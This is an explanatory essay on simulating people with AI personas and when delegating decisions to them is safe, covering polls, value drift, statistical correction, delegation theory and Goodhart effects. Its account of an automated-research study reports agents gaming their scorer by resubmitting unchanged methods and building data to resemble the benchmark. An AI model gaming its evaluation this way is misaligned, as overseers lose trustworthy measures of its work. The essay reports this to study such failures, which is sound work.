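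Carlsmith thinks people may *choose* to defer to some of their hypothetical selves, as they might choose whose advice to take. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is no more intelligent than he is. He would usually listen if it told him not to do something. If it built a civilisation of ghosts, he would trust them at first, but less as they became stranger. He thinks no fact determines when he should stop trusting them, and that he has to take responsibility for that decision.

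Christiano largely agreed. He called the idealised self a useful heuristic but said it doesn't really work as a definition of what is good. He suggested moving towards it in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. On this view, deferring makes most sense for someone in a bad position to think, such as a person busy avoiding a disaster.

How much to defer also depends on how settled the person's values are. A respondent to Carlsmith noted that people who are unsure what matters have the most to gain from further reflection. People with firm convictions can lose something, because a partly arbitrary procedure might lead them to abandon what they now think is worth fighting for.

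### What happens when real people deliberate

Deliberative polls such as America in One Room, which Wali and Tayyab used to test their personas, let researchers observe a few days of reflection, though not centuries of it. Some of these polls also survey a control group of people who don't attend. If attendees move 8 points on a question and the control group moves 3 because of something in the news, the event accounts for about 5.

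America in One Room had such a control group. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that the people who deliberated changed their policy views substantially and that the two parties' supporters moved closer together. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) reported that the participants and the control group still differed a year later in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement.

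So real people's answers do drift after only a long weekend of thought, although in some cases, such as the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors, the average answer hardly changes.

These polls are better evidence of people's views on policies than of their *values*. A voter who learns that a programme costs twice as much as they thought may turn against it without any change in values. The polls also combine briefings, experts, trained moderators and new acquaintances, so they can't show what people would have concluded by thinking alone, or by considering things in a different order.

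Experiments on moral judgement provide better evidence about the effect of order. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man. The order shouldn't matter, so one might expect training in philosophy to remove the effect.

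Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and non-philosophers. The order of the cases also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. The effects were no smaller for these participants, or for those who were familiar with the puzzle or had reported a stable opinion on it beforehand.

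The result about principles matters most for H. A biased verdict on one trolley case may have no further effect, but someone who adopts a principle because of it might apply that principle to many later cases. This would resemble, on a small scale, the chaotic early choices that worried the commenters in 2012. The experiments don't show that this happens. They measured judgements made close together, and a philosopher who discussed the cases with colleagues for a year might notice and correct the inconsistency.

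All of this evidence covers far less time than the thought experiment. A three-day event lasts about one twelve-thousandth of a century. The participants also went home to the same families, jobs and newspapers, none of which H would have, and these probably limited how far their views could move.

### Would the copy still care about its original?

A copy's values could change a great deal without making it dangerous to the original person. Cole Wyeth distinguishes two claims in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). *Weak upload sufficiency* is the claim that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original, so it would protect them and try to improve their life if it became the most powerful agent in the world. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, to the point that the upload even acts on the wishes the original had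 before the copying.

Wyeth is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not all. He relies largely on introspection: he would not exploit an upload of himself for labour, and doesn't think he would scheme against his original if he were the upload. This is some evidence about how one considerate person and his copy would treat each other just after the copying, but not about how a copy would behave after living apart for two hundred years.

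Wyeth worries about this too. An upload made only once would tend to drift away from the original unless someone took steps to prevent it, and would have to keep studying the original just to go on understanding their goals. Wyeth suspects that in most cases strong alignment would eventually decay into the weak kind, or perhaps something worse. (He would make the copy by training a model to imitate a person, which carries risks that a later section covers.)

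The original person's values change too, but much more slowly than a fast copy's. If the parent's upload runs a thousand times faster, it can think for a hundred years while the parent lives through about five weeks. The upload may reach the same answer the parent would have reached after that century, in which case its fidelity error is zero. But the parent who has to live with the decision is only five weeks older, may still be at 60, and has never heard the arguments that moved the upload to 70.

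One reader of the post commented that their values had changed over the previous ten years, so they expected a faster copy to diverge from them quickly. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge the change by the values it left them with. Carlsmith's point about self-approval supports the reader. A better test would be to ask the *earlier* person, before the change, whether they would accept it. Wyeth thought his younger self would have approved, but the reader could imagine being horrified by a version of themselves after hundreds of years of drift.

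Neither of them had a record of what their younger self would have said. Researchers could collect such records by asking people which of several possible changes they would welcome, then following up ten years later. Even so, people might at first reject a change because they didn't yet understand the reasons for it.

### Convergence, path dependence and deterioration

If the parent's upload returns from a century of thought with an answer of 95, there are at least three possible explanations. One is *convergence*, where the parent's reflection would lead to about 95 under any reasonable conditions. Another is *path dependence*, where the upload reached 95 because of what it happened to read first and would have reached 30 if it had started with something else. A third is *deterioration*, where the upload answers 95 because loneliness has left it obsessed with the subject.

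The parent has the most reason to defer to the upload if the change is convergence, and very little if it is deterioration. Path dependence is harder to judge. The parent might be able to reach either 95 or 30 by good reasoning, in which case the upload has found one of several acceptable answers.

A single run can't distinguish convergence from path dependence, even if the answer stops changing. For example, suppose a bag holds one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of white balls soon settles and hardly moves again, which looks like convergence. But if they start again with a new bag, the share will settle at a different level, and every level from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Opinions could behave the same way if accepting one argument made similar arguments more persuasive.

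The remedy is to run many copies from the same starting point and vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the reading. Each copy should also take tests on subjects unrelated to the ban, such as arithmetic, memory and spotting contradictions. The results would differ roughly as follows:

| | Differences between copies over time | Scores on unrelated tests | Effect of rest and company |
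|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Shrink | Steady | Small |
| Path dependence | Persist or grow | Steady | Small |
| Deterioration | Could shrink or grow | Fall | May restore earlier views |

Agreement among copies would not be enough, because a hundred isolated copies might all go mad in the same way. Carlsmith raises a stranger possibility, that some idea might take over every version of a person who thinks for long enough and still be wrong for them. The tests in the table would not detect this, because the copies could still do arithmetic well.

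Wyeth's example of deterioration is an upload that runs 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. If a friend took a day to answer its email, the upload would wait about 27 years for the reply. The harm might come from isolation rather than speed, and an experimenter could check this by giving some of the copies companions who run equally fast. If only the solitary copies went insane, Christiano's answer to the prisoner objection would look better, although H would still have to create the companions before the loneliness took effect.

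## Why can a bounded task survive an imperfect simulation?

If a moderator has a delegate sort ten thousand comments into rude and acceptable, the delegate only has to produce labels that the moderator would accept this week. It doesn't need to share the moderator's values in general, and it doesn't matter how a century of reflection would change those values. Bounded tasks also tend to have protections that limit the harm from a delegate's errors. But each protection depends on certain conditions, and a task can look bounded without meeting them.

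### Checking the answer

Suppose a tenant wants a letter asking the landlord for a lower rent, and only 30% of the delegate's drafts say what the tenant would want to say. The tenant can reject the others and ask again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, the chance that at least one draft is good is 97%. The delegate imitates the tenant no better than before, but the tenant can recognise a good letter more easily than write one. To find it, the tenant may have to read all ten drafts.

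The tries may not be independent. Suppose the delegate succeeds on 60% of its tries for half of the letters and always fails on the other half, because the tenant's record leaves out an old quarrel with the landlord. Its average success rate is still 30%, but ten tries now produce a good version of only about half of the letters.

The check can also let bad answers through. If every good answer passes and a share *f* of the bad ones does too, the first answer to pass is good with probability

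p / (p + (1 − p) f)

When f is 10%, a delegate that succeeds on 30% of tries ends up with a good answer 81% of the time, but one that succeeds on 3% of tries ends up with a good answer only 24% of the time. Extra tries raise the chance that some answer will pass the check, but not the chance that a passing answer is good. A weak delegate therefore needs a stricter check than a strong one.

With ten thousand comments, the moderator can check only a sample. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of fifty will include at least one wrong label 92% of the time, but if 1% are wrong, the chance is only 39%. Even if 600 labels (6%) are wrong, about one sample in twenty would contain no wrong labels.

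A check of this kind compares the delegate's answer with h(q,0), the principal's view today, which is the right standard for sorting comments. A principal who wants to know what they would think after a year of reflection has no such answer to check against.

### Averaging several answers

If nobody can check an answer, the principal can at least collect several and average them. Let *b* be the bias that all the answers share, *v* the variance of their random errors and *n* the number of answers. The typical error of the average (strictly, the root mean square error) is about

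√(b² + v/n)

Suppose personas of a parent overstate support for a social media ban by 6 points, with a random scatter of about 10 points around that. A single answer is typically off by 11.7 points, the average of ten by 6.8 and the average of a hundred by 6.1. Averaging more answers can't bring the typical error below 6 points. Using several different models helps if their biases differ, but personas built on different models share many of the distortions that Peng and colleagues found.

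Voting has the same weakness. If each run of a persona gives the principal's answer to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, the majority of eleven independent runs is right 75% of the time. But if a gap in the record makes each run right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. Voting makes the persona more consistent in both cases, and someone could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

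### Correcting the average with a few real answers

Removing a shared bias requires measuring it against real people. Suppose a tenants' union wants to know its 10,000 members' average support for a rent cap, from 0 to 100. It asks 100 members chosen at random, who average 55, and builds a persona of each of the 10,000 members. The personas of the 100 average 61, which is 6 points too high. The personas of the other 9,900 average 62, and subtracting 6 gives an estimate of 56.

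Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of language models as study participants, write the estimator in a form that starts from the real answers:

estimate = H + λ (P_rest − P_sample)

Here H is the average real answer (55), P_rest is the average answer from the personas of everyone else (62), and P_sample is the average answer from the personas of the people who answered (61). The weight λ sets how much the personas count. With λ = 1 the estimate is 56, and with λ = 0 the union ignores the personas and reports 55. Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate least noisy.

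The personas help because any 100 people may be slightly unusual. In this example, the sampled members' personas support the cap a little less than the other personas do, so the sampled members may also support it less than the other members do. However inaccurate the personas are, they don't bias the estimate in large samples, as long as the 100 members come from the same population as the rest and the model has not trained on their answers.

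How much the hint is worth depends on *r*, the correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with unlimited persona answers, the variance of the estimate falls from σ²/n to about σ²(1 − r²)/n, where σ² is the variance of people's answers and *n* is now the number of people who answered. The real answers are then worth as much as a larger sample, by a factor of

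1 / (1 − r²)

| Correlation between people and personas | What 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.36 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

For a simple average, this factor reflects a limit on what the predictions can contribute, not a weakness of one method. However, a curved adjustment can sometimes get more out of the predictions than the straight-line adjustment above.

At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found between people and their personas, simulation would therefore add as much information as four extra people per hundred. Hullman and colleagues report somewhat larger gains from other work. In one study, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 real decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two large social surveys the gain was at most 14%. The formula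 gives gains of that size for a correlation of about 0.35.

A better model would help only up to a point, because people answer the same question differently on different days and no model can predict that variation. Labels for text are usually less noisy, as Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* points out, so a better model can help much more there. The moderator is therefore better placed to use this method than a pollster.

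*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, from September 2026, found even smaller gains. It examined 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, each of which compared two versions of a task. To reduce the number of people needed, a persona has to predict which people will answer unusually high or low among those who saw the same version. The median correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, would make data from 100 people about as informative as data from 107.

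The study then tested whether personas could make up for recruiting only 90% of an experiment's planned participants. This would require a correlation of about 0.32. In 500 simulated attempts for each experiment at its actual size, the personas never made up the shortfall.

Some of these personas would have passed a test that compared only group-level effects. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, the standardised effect was 0.76 for the people and 0.94 for the personas, which looks like a successful replication. But the correlation between individual people's answers and their personas' answers was 0.003, so the personas contained almost no information about who would differ from the average.

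Real answers can remove much more bias than these gains suggest. A second test in the same study measured how badly Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. Correcting a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 people's answers cut its average distance from the human results from 75 points to 7. Such a correction can greatly improve an average even when the personas are very poor, but it can't supply the missing information about individuals.

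This limits its use for delegates. The union learns its members' average view, but Ana's persona will still cast the wrong vote if it is wrong about her. The moderator could label 100 comments by hand and correct the estimated *share* of rude comments without finding out which of the other labels are wrong. Those errors can distort later analyses. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate were used in a statistical analysis without correction. The result was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen if the errors are related to what is being analyzed. For example, if the delegate tends to mistake teenagers' slang for rudeness, a comparison of age groups will make teenagers look ruder than they are.

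### A narrow answer and a short run

A delegate that can only vote yes or no has few ways to go wrong. Suppose the parent's considered support for the ban is *m* points above 50, the level at which no becomes yes, and the delegate's error follows a bell curve with no bias and a standard deviation of *s*. The delegate then casts the wrong vote with probability

Φ(−m/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If s is 15, the risk is 9% for a parent at 70 and 37% for a parent at 55. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because a parent at 55 hardly minds which way the vote goes. The formula assumes there is no bias, however. If the persona is always 25 points too low, the parent at 70 gets the wrong vote most of the time.

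A narrow answer also makes it harder for the principal to notice the delegate's mistakes. A parent may be able to tell from a page of reasoning that the delegate has misunderstood them, but not from a bare "no."

Short runs limit the errors that build up as a persona thinks or talks. Making a run ten times shorter cuts imitation learning's worst-case bound on the expected number of mistakes a hundredfold. A short run does not reduce the error the persona starts with. Errors may also build up across short runs if the delegate keeps notes, as Habermolt's agents do, because a mistake in the notes carries over into later runs.

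### Limiting the loss

A tenant who lets a delegate negotiate a lease can set a maximum rent. Let *q* be the chance of a costly mistake, *C* the most it can cost and *d* the chance that the tenant notices in time to cancel. If cancelling is free, the expected loss is at most

q × C × (1 − d)

Suppose the maximum rent is $50 a month more than the tenant could have negotiated alone, or $600 over a year. With a 20% chance of a mistake and a 50% chance of noticing it, the expected loss is at most $60. If the delegate saves several evenings of emails, it may be worth using even though it often misjudges the tenant.

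A cap limits only the losses it covers. The delegate could keep the rent below the maximum and still give up the right to prompt repairs, or reveal that the tenant can't afford to move. The option to cancel doesn't help if the tenant never learns that something went wrong, which can easily happen with a lease. In that case *d* is close to zero and the expected loss is $120.

### Deciding whether to delegate

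*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for a principal who is unsure of both an AI's values and its competence. Its three factors are how closely the AI's values match the principal's, how accurate the AI's beliefs are, and the AI's *reach*, meaning the choices it can access.

In the simplest version, the principal or the AI receives offers and can accept or refuse each one. Let *G* be the average gain from the good offers that they accept, and *L* the average loss from accepting bad offers and refusing good ones. The principal should delegate if

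G(AI) − L(AI) ≥ G(self) − L(self)

The principal works out all four quantities using their own values and beliefs. The two parties may receive different offers, so each side of the comparison uses the offers that party would actually receive.

In one example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs but different reach. Each opens a box if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes of mixed quality, while Bob also has access to two that always pay. Bob scores 1.57 and Alice scores 0.11, so she would do well to let him choose, even if he kept a small fee. Wider reach can also make delegation worse. A delegate that negotiates with twenty landlords at once may find a better flat than the tenant would have, but it may also meet a landlord whose AI system is good at manipulating it.

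Under the framework, some fidelity errors are advantages. A persona that knows more tenancy law than the tenant is a worse imitation of the tenant, because it would spot clauses that the tenant would miss. In a negotiation, that extra knowledge may be the best reason to use the persona, provided it still matches the tenant's priorities.

Herrmann and colleagues contrast such limited arrangements with *universal delegation*, where the principal would rather hand over every possible decision than make it personally. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, this requires near-perfect alignment. For every pair of acts, if the principal would prefer one after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must prefer it too. If they disagreed about even one pair, the principal shouldn't let the AI choose between those two acts.

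A limited set of decisions can tolerate such disagreements. Suppose the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered one bet on it, at a price not yet known. The AI will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal considers these estimates far too cautious, and believes that rain is certain if the estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. If a ticket that pays $1 for rain costs 90 cents, the AI will refuse it even when its estimate is 60%. The principal would buy the ticket after learning that estimate, but has to decide whether to delegate before learning it, and would refuse the ticket without it. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the AI will buy it only when the principal believes rain is certain, which is better than the principal could do without the estimate. Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, whatever the price.

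The framework assumes that both parties have stable preferences and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not behave like this, and personas often don't, since the wording of a landlord's message can change who the persona seems to be. The principal also needs some idea of which decisions will come up, which a tenant can reasonably guess for one lease but hardly for the rest of their life.

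### Research with a score and research without one

Two pieces of work from Anthropic researchers in August 2026 suggest how much a good check matters. In both, language models did part of an AI safety researcher's job. The models stood in for experts in general rather than copying any individual, so they were not strictly simulated delegates, but the same protections apply.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to users who are wrong, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program.

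Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method closed. The program combined the scores from several benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

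For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the problems, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, because the people had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Much of the agents' advantage came from making so many attempts, as in the formula for repeated tries.

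The check also had to be protected from cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. By the same formula, a bad method will eventually pass if it is submitted enough times. Other agents built training data to resemble the benchmark. Even without cheating, methods tuned on a single benchmark failed to generalise.

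*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a part of research that has no such score, judging which proposals are worth pursuing. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave ratings at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing. The estimate for other human experts is 77%, or 83% by another method that covers only 50 of the pairs.

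Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers cancels a simple preference for whichever proposal comes first. But the models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. Averaging doesn't remove this bias because it is the same in either order.

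The human experts were not a very reliable check either. Before the discussions and the selection of confident ratings, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. To see what this means for a delegate, suppose 30% of its proposals are good and a judge sorts each proposal into good or bad with 60% accuracy. Only 39% of the proposals that pass will be good. With 77% accuracy the figure is 59%, which is still a poor basis for spending a year on something. (The benchmark measures choices between pairs, so this is only an illustration.)

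*IdeaTaste* (2026), from November, tested agents on writing proposals instead of judging them. The agents read a research area's literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which fell well short when compared with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers pursued.

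The comparison between the two August studies is not controlled. The agents could learn from each score and try again, whereas the judges got no feedback. In addition, TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed. A fairer comparison would have agents carry out both proposals in each pair and see which one worked, but for many questions about future AI systems, nobody knows how to measure success.

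### Predicting what a patient would want

Earp and colleagues propose a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, a model that would predict what patients who can't speak for themselves would want. Its task is narrow, but most of the other protections are missing. The patient can't check the answer, so generating ten answers wouldn't help. Answers from other patients could correct the model's average without correcting its prediction for this patient. If the doctors withdraw life support, they can't undo the decision.

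The case for the predictor therefore depends on how it compares with the person who would decide in its place, usually a relative. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. A model could therefore make many mistakes and still be more accurate than a patient's family, though it is not yet known whether this one would be.

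Accuracy alone doesn't settle how to use a prediction, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let *A* be the harm of stopping a treatment that the patient would have wanted, and *B* the harm of continuing one that they would have refused. If the model gives a probability *p* that the patient would refuse, stopping has the lower expected harm only when

p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly stopping is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing, the doctors should stop only when *p* is above 90%. A predictor that is right 75% of the time overall might still be useful if it can pick out the cases in which it is 95% likely to be right.

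This would work only if the model's stated probabilities were accurate. Researchers could test them on people who can still answer, but most of those people would be imagining an illness they don't have. Someone who says at 50 that they would refuse a ventilator may feel differently at 80, when refusing would mean dying that week. A model that correctly predicted the earlier answer could therefore still be wrong about the later one.

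Doctors can sometimes make the decision more reversible, for example by continuing treatment for two weeks and then reviewing it, which gives the patient some chance of recovering enough to answer. A patient who would have refused receives unwanted treatment in the meantime, but the doctors avoid acting at once on a prediction that nobody can check.

### When small decisions add up

A delegate can also do serious harm through decisions that are each harmless. If it makes *N* decisions with a loss cap of *C* on each, the total loss can reach N × C. How close it comes to that limit depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose a delegate makes a thousand small purchases a year and overspends by $1 on average, with a random error of about $10 either way. The random errors largely cancel, typically leaving a total of about $316 (10 times the square root of 1,000). The average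 overspend adds up to $1,000, though nobody would notice it in a single purchase.

The risk of a rare disaster also accumulates over many decisions. If each decision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. This is the formula for repeated tries, with disasters counted in place of successes.

Some small decisions also add up to a large change that nobody chose. Suppose a delegate answers someone's work emails and accepts slightly more requests than that person would have. Each extra commitment takes an hour and is easy to cancel. After three years, though, the person may have a different job from the one they wanted, and colleagues who rely on them to keep doing it. They would have wanted to think hard about a change of career, but it never came up as a decision because the delegate considered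 each request separately.

The same can happen across many principals. If ten thousand tenants use delegates built on a model that gives in slightly too easily, each may pay only $10 a month too much. But landlords use recent rents to set new ones, so the next round of negotiations starts from a higher figure, even for tenants who negotiate for themselves. A cap on each lease wouldn't prevent this. Someone would have to compare the delegates' leases as a group with leases tenants had negotiated themselves, while enough of those remained.

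## Why are questions about overall values less forgiving?

Suppose Ana asks her delegate to write down what her life should contain and how much each part matters. She, or an AI system working for her, will then use this statement to choose jobs, plan her weeks and decide where to live. With a lease or a batch of comments, someone can usually check the answer, cap the loss or try again. Those protections mostly fail here for several separate reasons, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

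### The answer becomes the standard

Nobody knows what Ana would conclude after long thought, so she can't check the statement against that. She could check it against her present opinions, but she asked for the statement because she thought those were incomplete.

She could test the statement by living by it for a while, but she would need a standard for judging the results. If she uses the statement itself, she won't see its errors. Suppose that after long thought she would give work 40% of the weight and friendship 60%, but the delegate's statement gives them 70% and 30%. She takes a demanding job. After a year, her work has improved from 5 to 9 out of 10 and her friendships have fallen from 7 to 3.

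| | Before the job | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the delegate's weights | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Score with the weights Ana would reach | 6.2 | 5.4 |

By the delegate's weights the year was a success, though it made her life worse by the weights she would have chosen.

Ana can still catch some errors. She would reject a statement that she should never see her sister again, and if she is miserable after a year, she may suspect a mistake. But gross errors are easier to catch this way than moderate ones, and someone who prizes achievement might consider a miserable year worth it. Her approval after ten years would also be weak evidence that the delegate was right, because if it had made an error, that error would have helped produce her approval.

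### One record, several sets of values

A fuller record of Ana's life would help a delegate predict what she will do. But Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even perfect predictions of someone's behaviour don't settle what that person values. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* R assigns a value to each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those values into choices, with whatever biases and mistakes the person has. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

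p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. Suppose Ana works late every time she could have seen her friends instead. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ana values more | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Sensibly | More interesting work |
| Friends | Badly, because any unread email feels urgent | Blocking her email after six |
| Friends | Perversely, always taking the option she values less | The opposite of whatever she picks |
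| Neither | By habit | Nothing in particular |

All four explanations predict that she will work late tomorrow. The perverse one is absurd, but we can't reject it without an assumption about how people choose, and we can't get that assumption from a record of her choices.

The same problem arises for every possible reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the observed behaviour always fits. When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. The absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but don't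 prove, that this takes a longer program.

Choosing the simplest program that fits someone's behaviour also doesn't distinguish their values from the exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every value and have the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

Critics have objected that this argument would also apply to physics, where one could reverse parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, yet a preference for simple theories works well. Defenders answer that physics divides naturally into laws and starting conditions, whereas behaviour has no equally natural division into values and mistakes.

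Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when a friend is acting against their own interests. Language models have learned from a lot of text in which people judge one another, so they can probably dismiss the perverse explanation of Ana's evenings. But people who know Ana well might disagree about whether her devotion to work is a value or a compulsion, and the delegate would have to take a side.

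Ana's own account of herself would help, but we would have to interpret it too, because she might say out of politeness that she values her friends more. Better imitation doesn't remove the problem, because a persona with no fidelity error would work late whenever Ana would, and we could explain its behaviour in the same four ways.

### Searching for the best option finds the errors

A small error in Ana's statement can become a large one when someone uses the statement to search for the best option. Suppose an AI system scores 100 equally good plans for her next decade. Each score has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, so on average it will look 25 points better than it is.

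The size of this effect depends on the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation:

m(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

| Number of plans compared | Overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
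| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the standard examples and gives several reasons why the effect may be weaker in practice. The effect is strongest when the options are equally good. If one plan is truly much better than the rest, it will usually score highest because it is the best. Errors that all the plans share also do less harm, since a delegate that overrates every plan by 10 points still ranks them correctly. If Ana knows how noisy the scores are and how much plans usually differ, she can also discount high scores in proportion to the noise.

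Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the overrating when the plans differ in true quality:

√(V(1 − λ)) × m(n)

Here V is the variance of the errors, and λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the plans' true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that λ is 0.5. The best-looking of a million plans will then seem about 34 points better than it is, which will disappoint Ana. But it will also be about 34 points better than the average plan, so she will still have gained a lot from the search.

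#### Rare but very large errors

That gain depends on the errors following something like a bell curve. A distribution with a *heavy tail* produces extreme values much more often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider accepting only options that score above a threshold, then continually raising the threshold. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values don't, the accepted options end up no better on average than options picked at random, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and are independent of the true values, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising, provided that true values have no upper limit.

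A gap in a persona's record could cause errors that are rare but very large. Suppose one plan in ten thousand involves something the record leaves out, and this inflates the plan's score by 200 points. A search of 100 plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, but a search of a million will include about a hundred, and one of them will almost certainly get the highest score. Testing the persona on a few hundred ordinary plans would probably not have revealed the problem.

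Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score text by how much people would like it, and found the scores mostly consistent with a light tail. That is mildly reassuring, but neither model was imitating a particular person, and the researchers think errors probably aren't independent of true value in practice.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) leaves open how best to estimate a distribution's tail from a sample, and suggests that stopping short of full optimisation is sometimes safer. For example, Ana might pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of the plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

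#### Values that the statement leaves out

Leaving a value out of the statement can do more damage than noise in a score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things but gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. If the AI pursues its goal until it can improve no further, everything the goal omits falls to its minimum. The AI needn't be hostile for this to happen, because moving resources away from the omitted things improves its score as long as any remain there.

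Suppose Ana cares equally about pay, status, friendship and rest. She gives each a score of zero or more, and limited time and energy keep the sum of the squared scores at 100 or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this constraint in an example about recommending online content. Her delegate's statement mentions only pay and status, and an AI system acts on it.

| | Pay | Status | Friendship | Rest | The AI's score | Ana's total |
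|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of this process, Ana has good reason to be pleased with the statement. If friendship could fall below zero, into loneliness or hostility, she could end up much worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if the omitted things can fall far enough and limited resources prevent the other things from making up for it. This result doesn't depend on random error, so averaging many versions of the statement wouldn't help if they all left out friendship.

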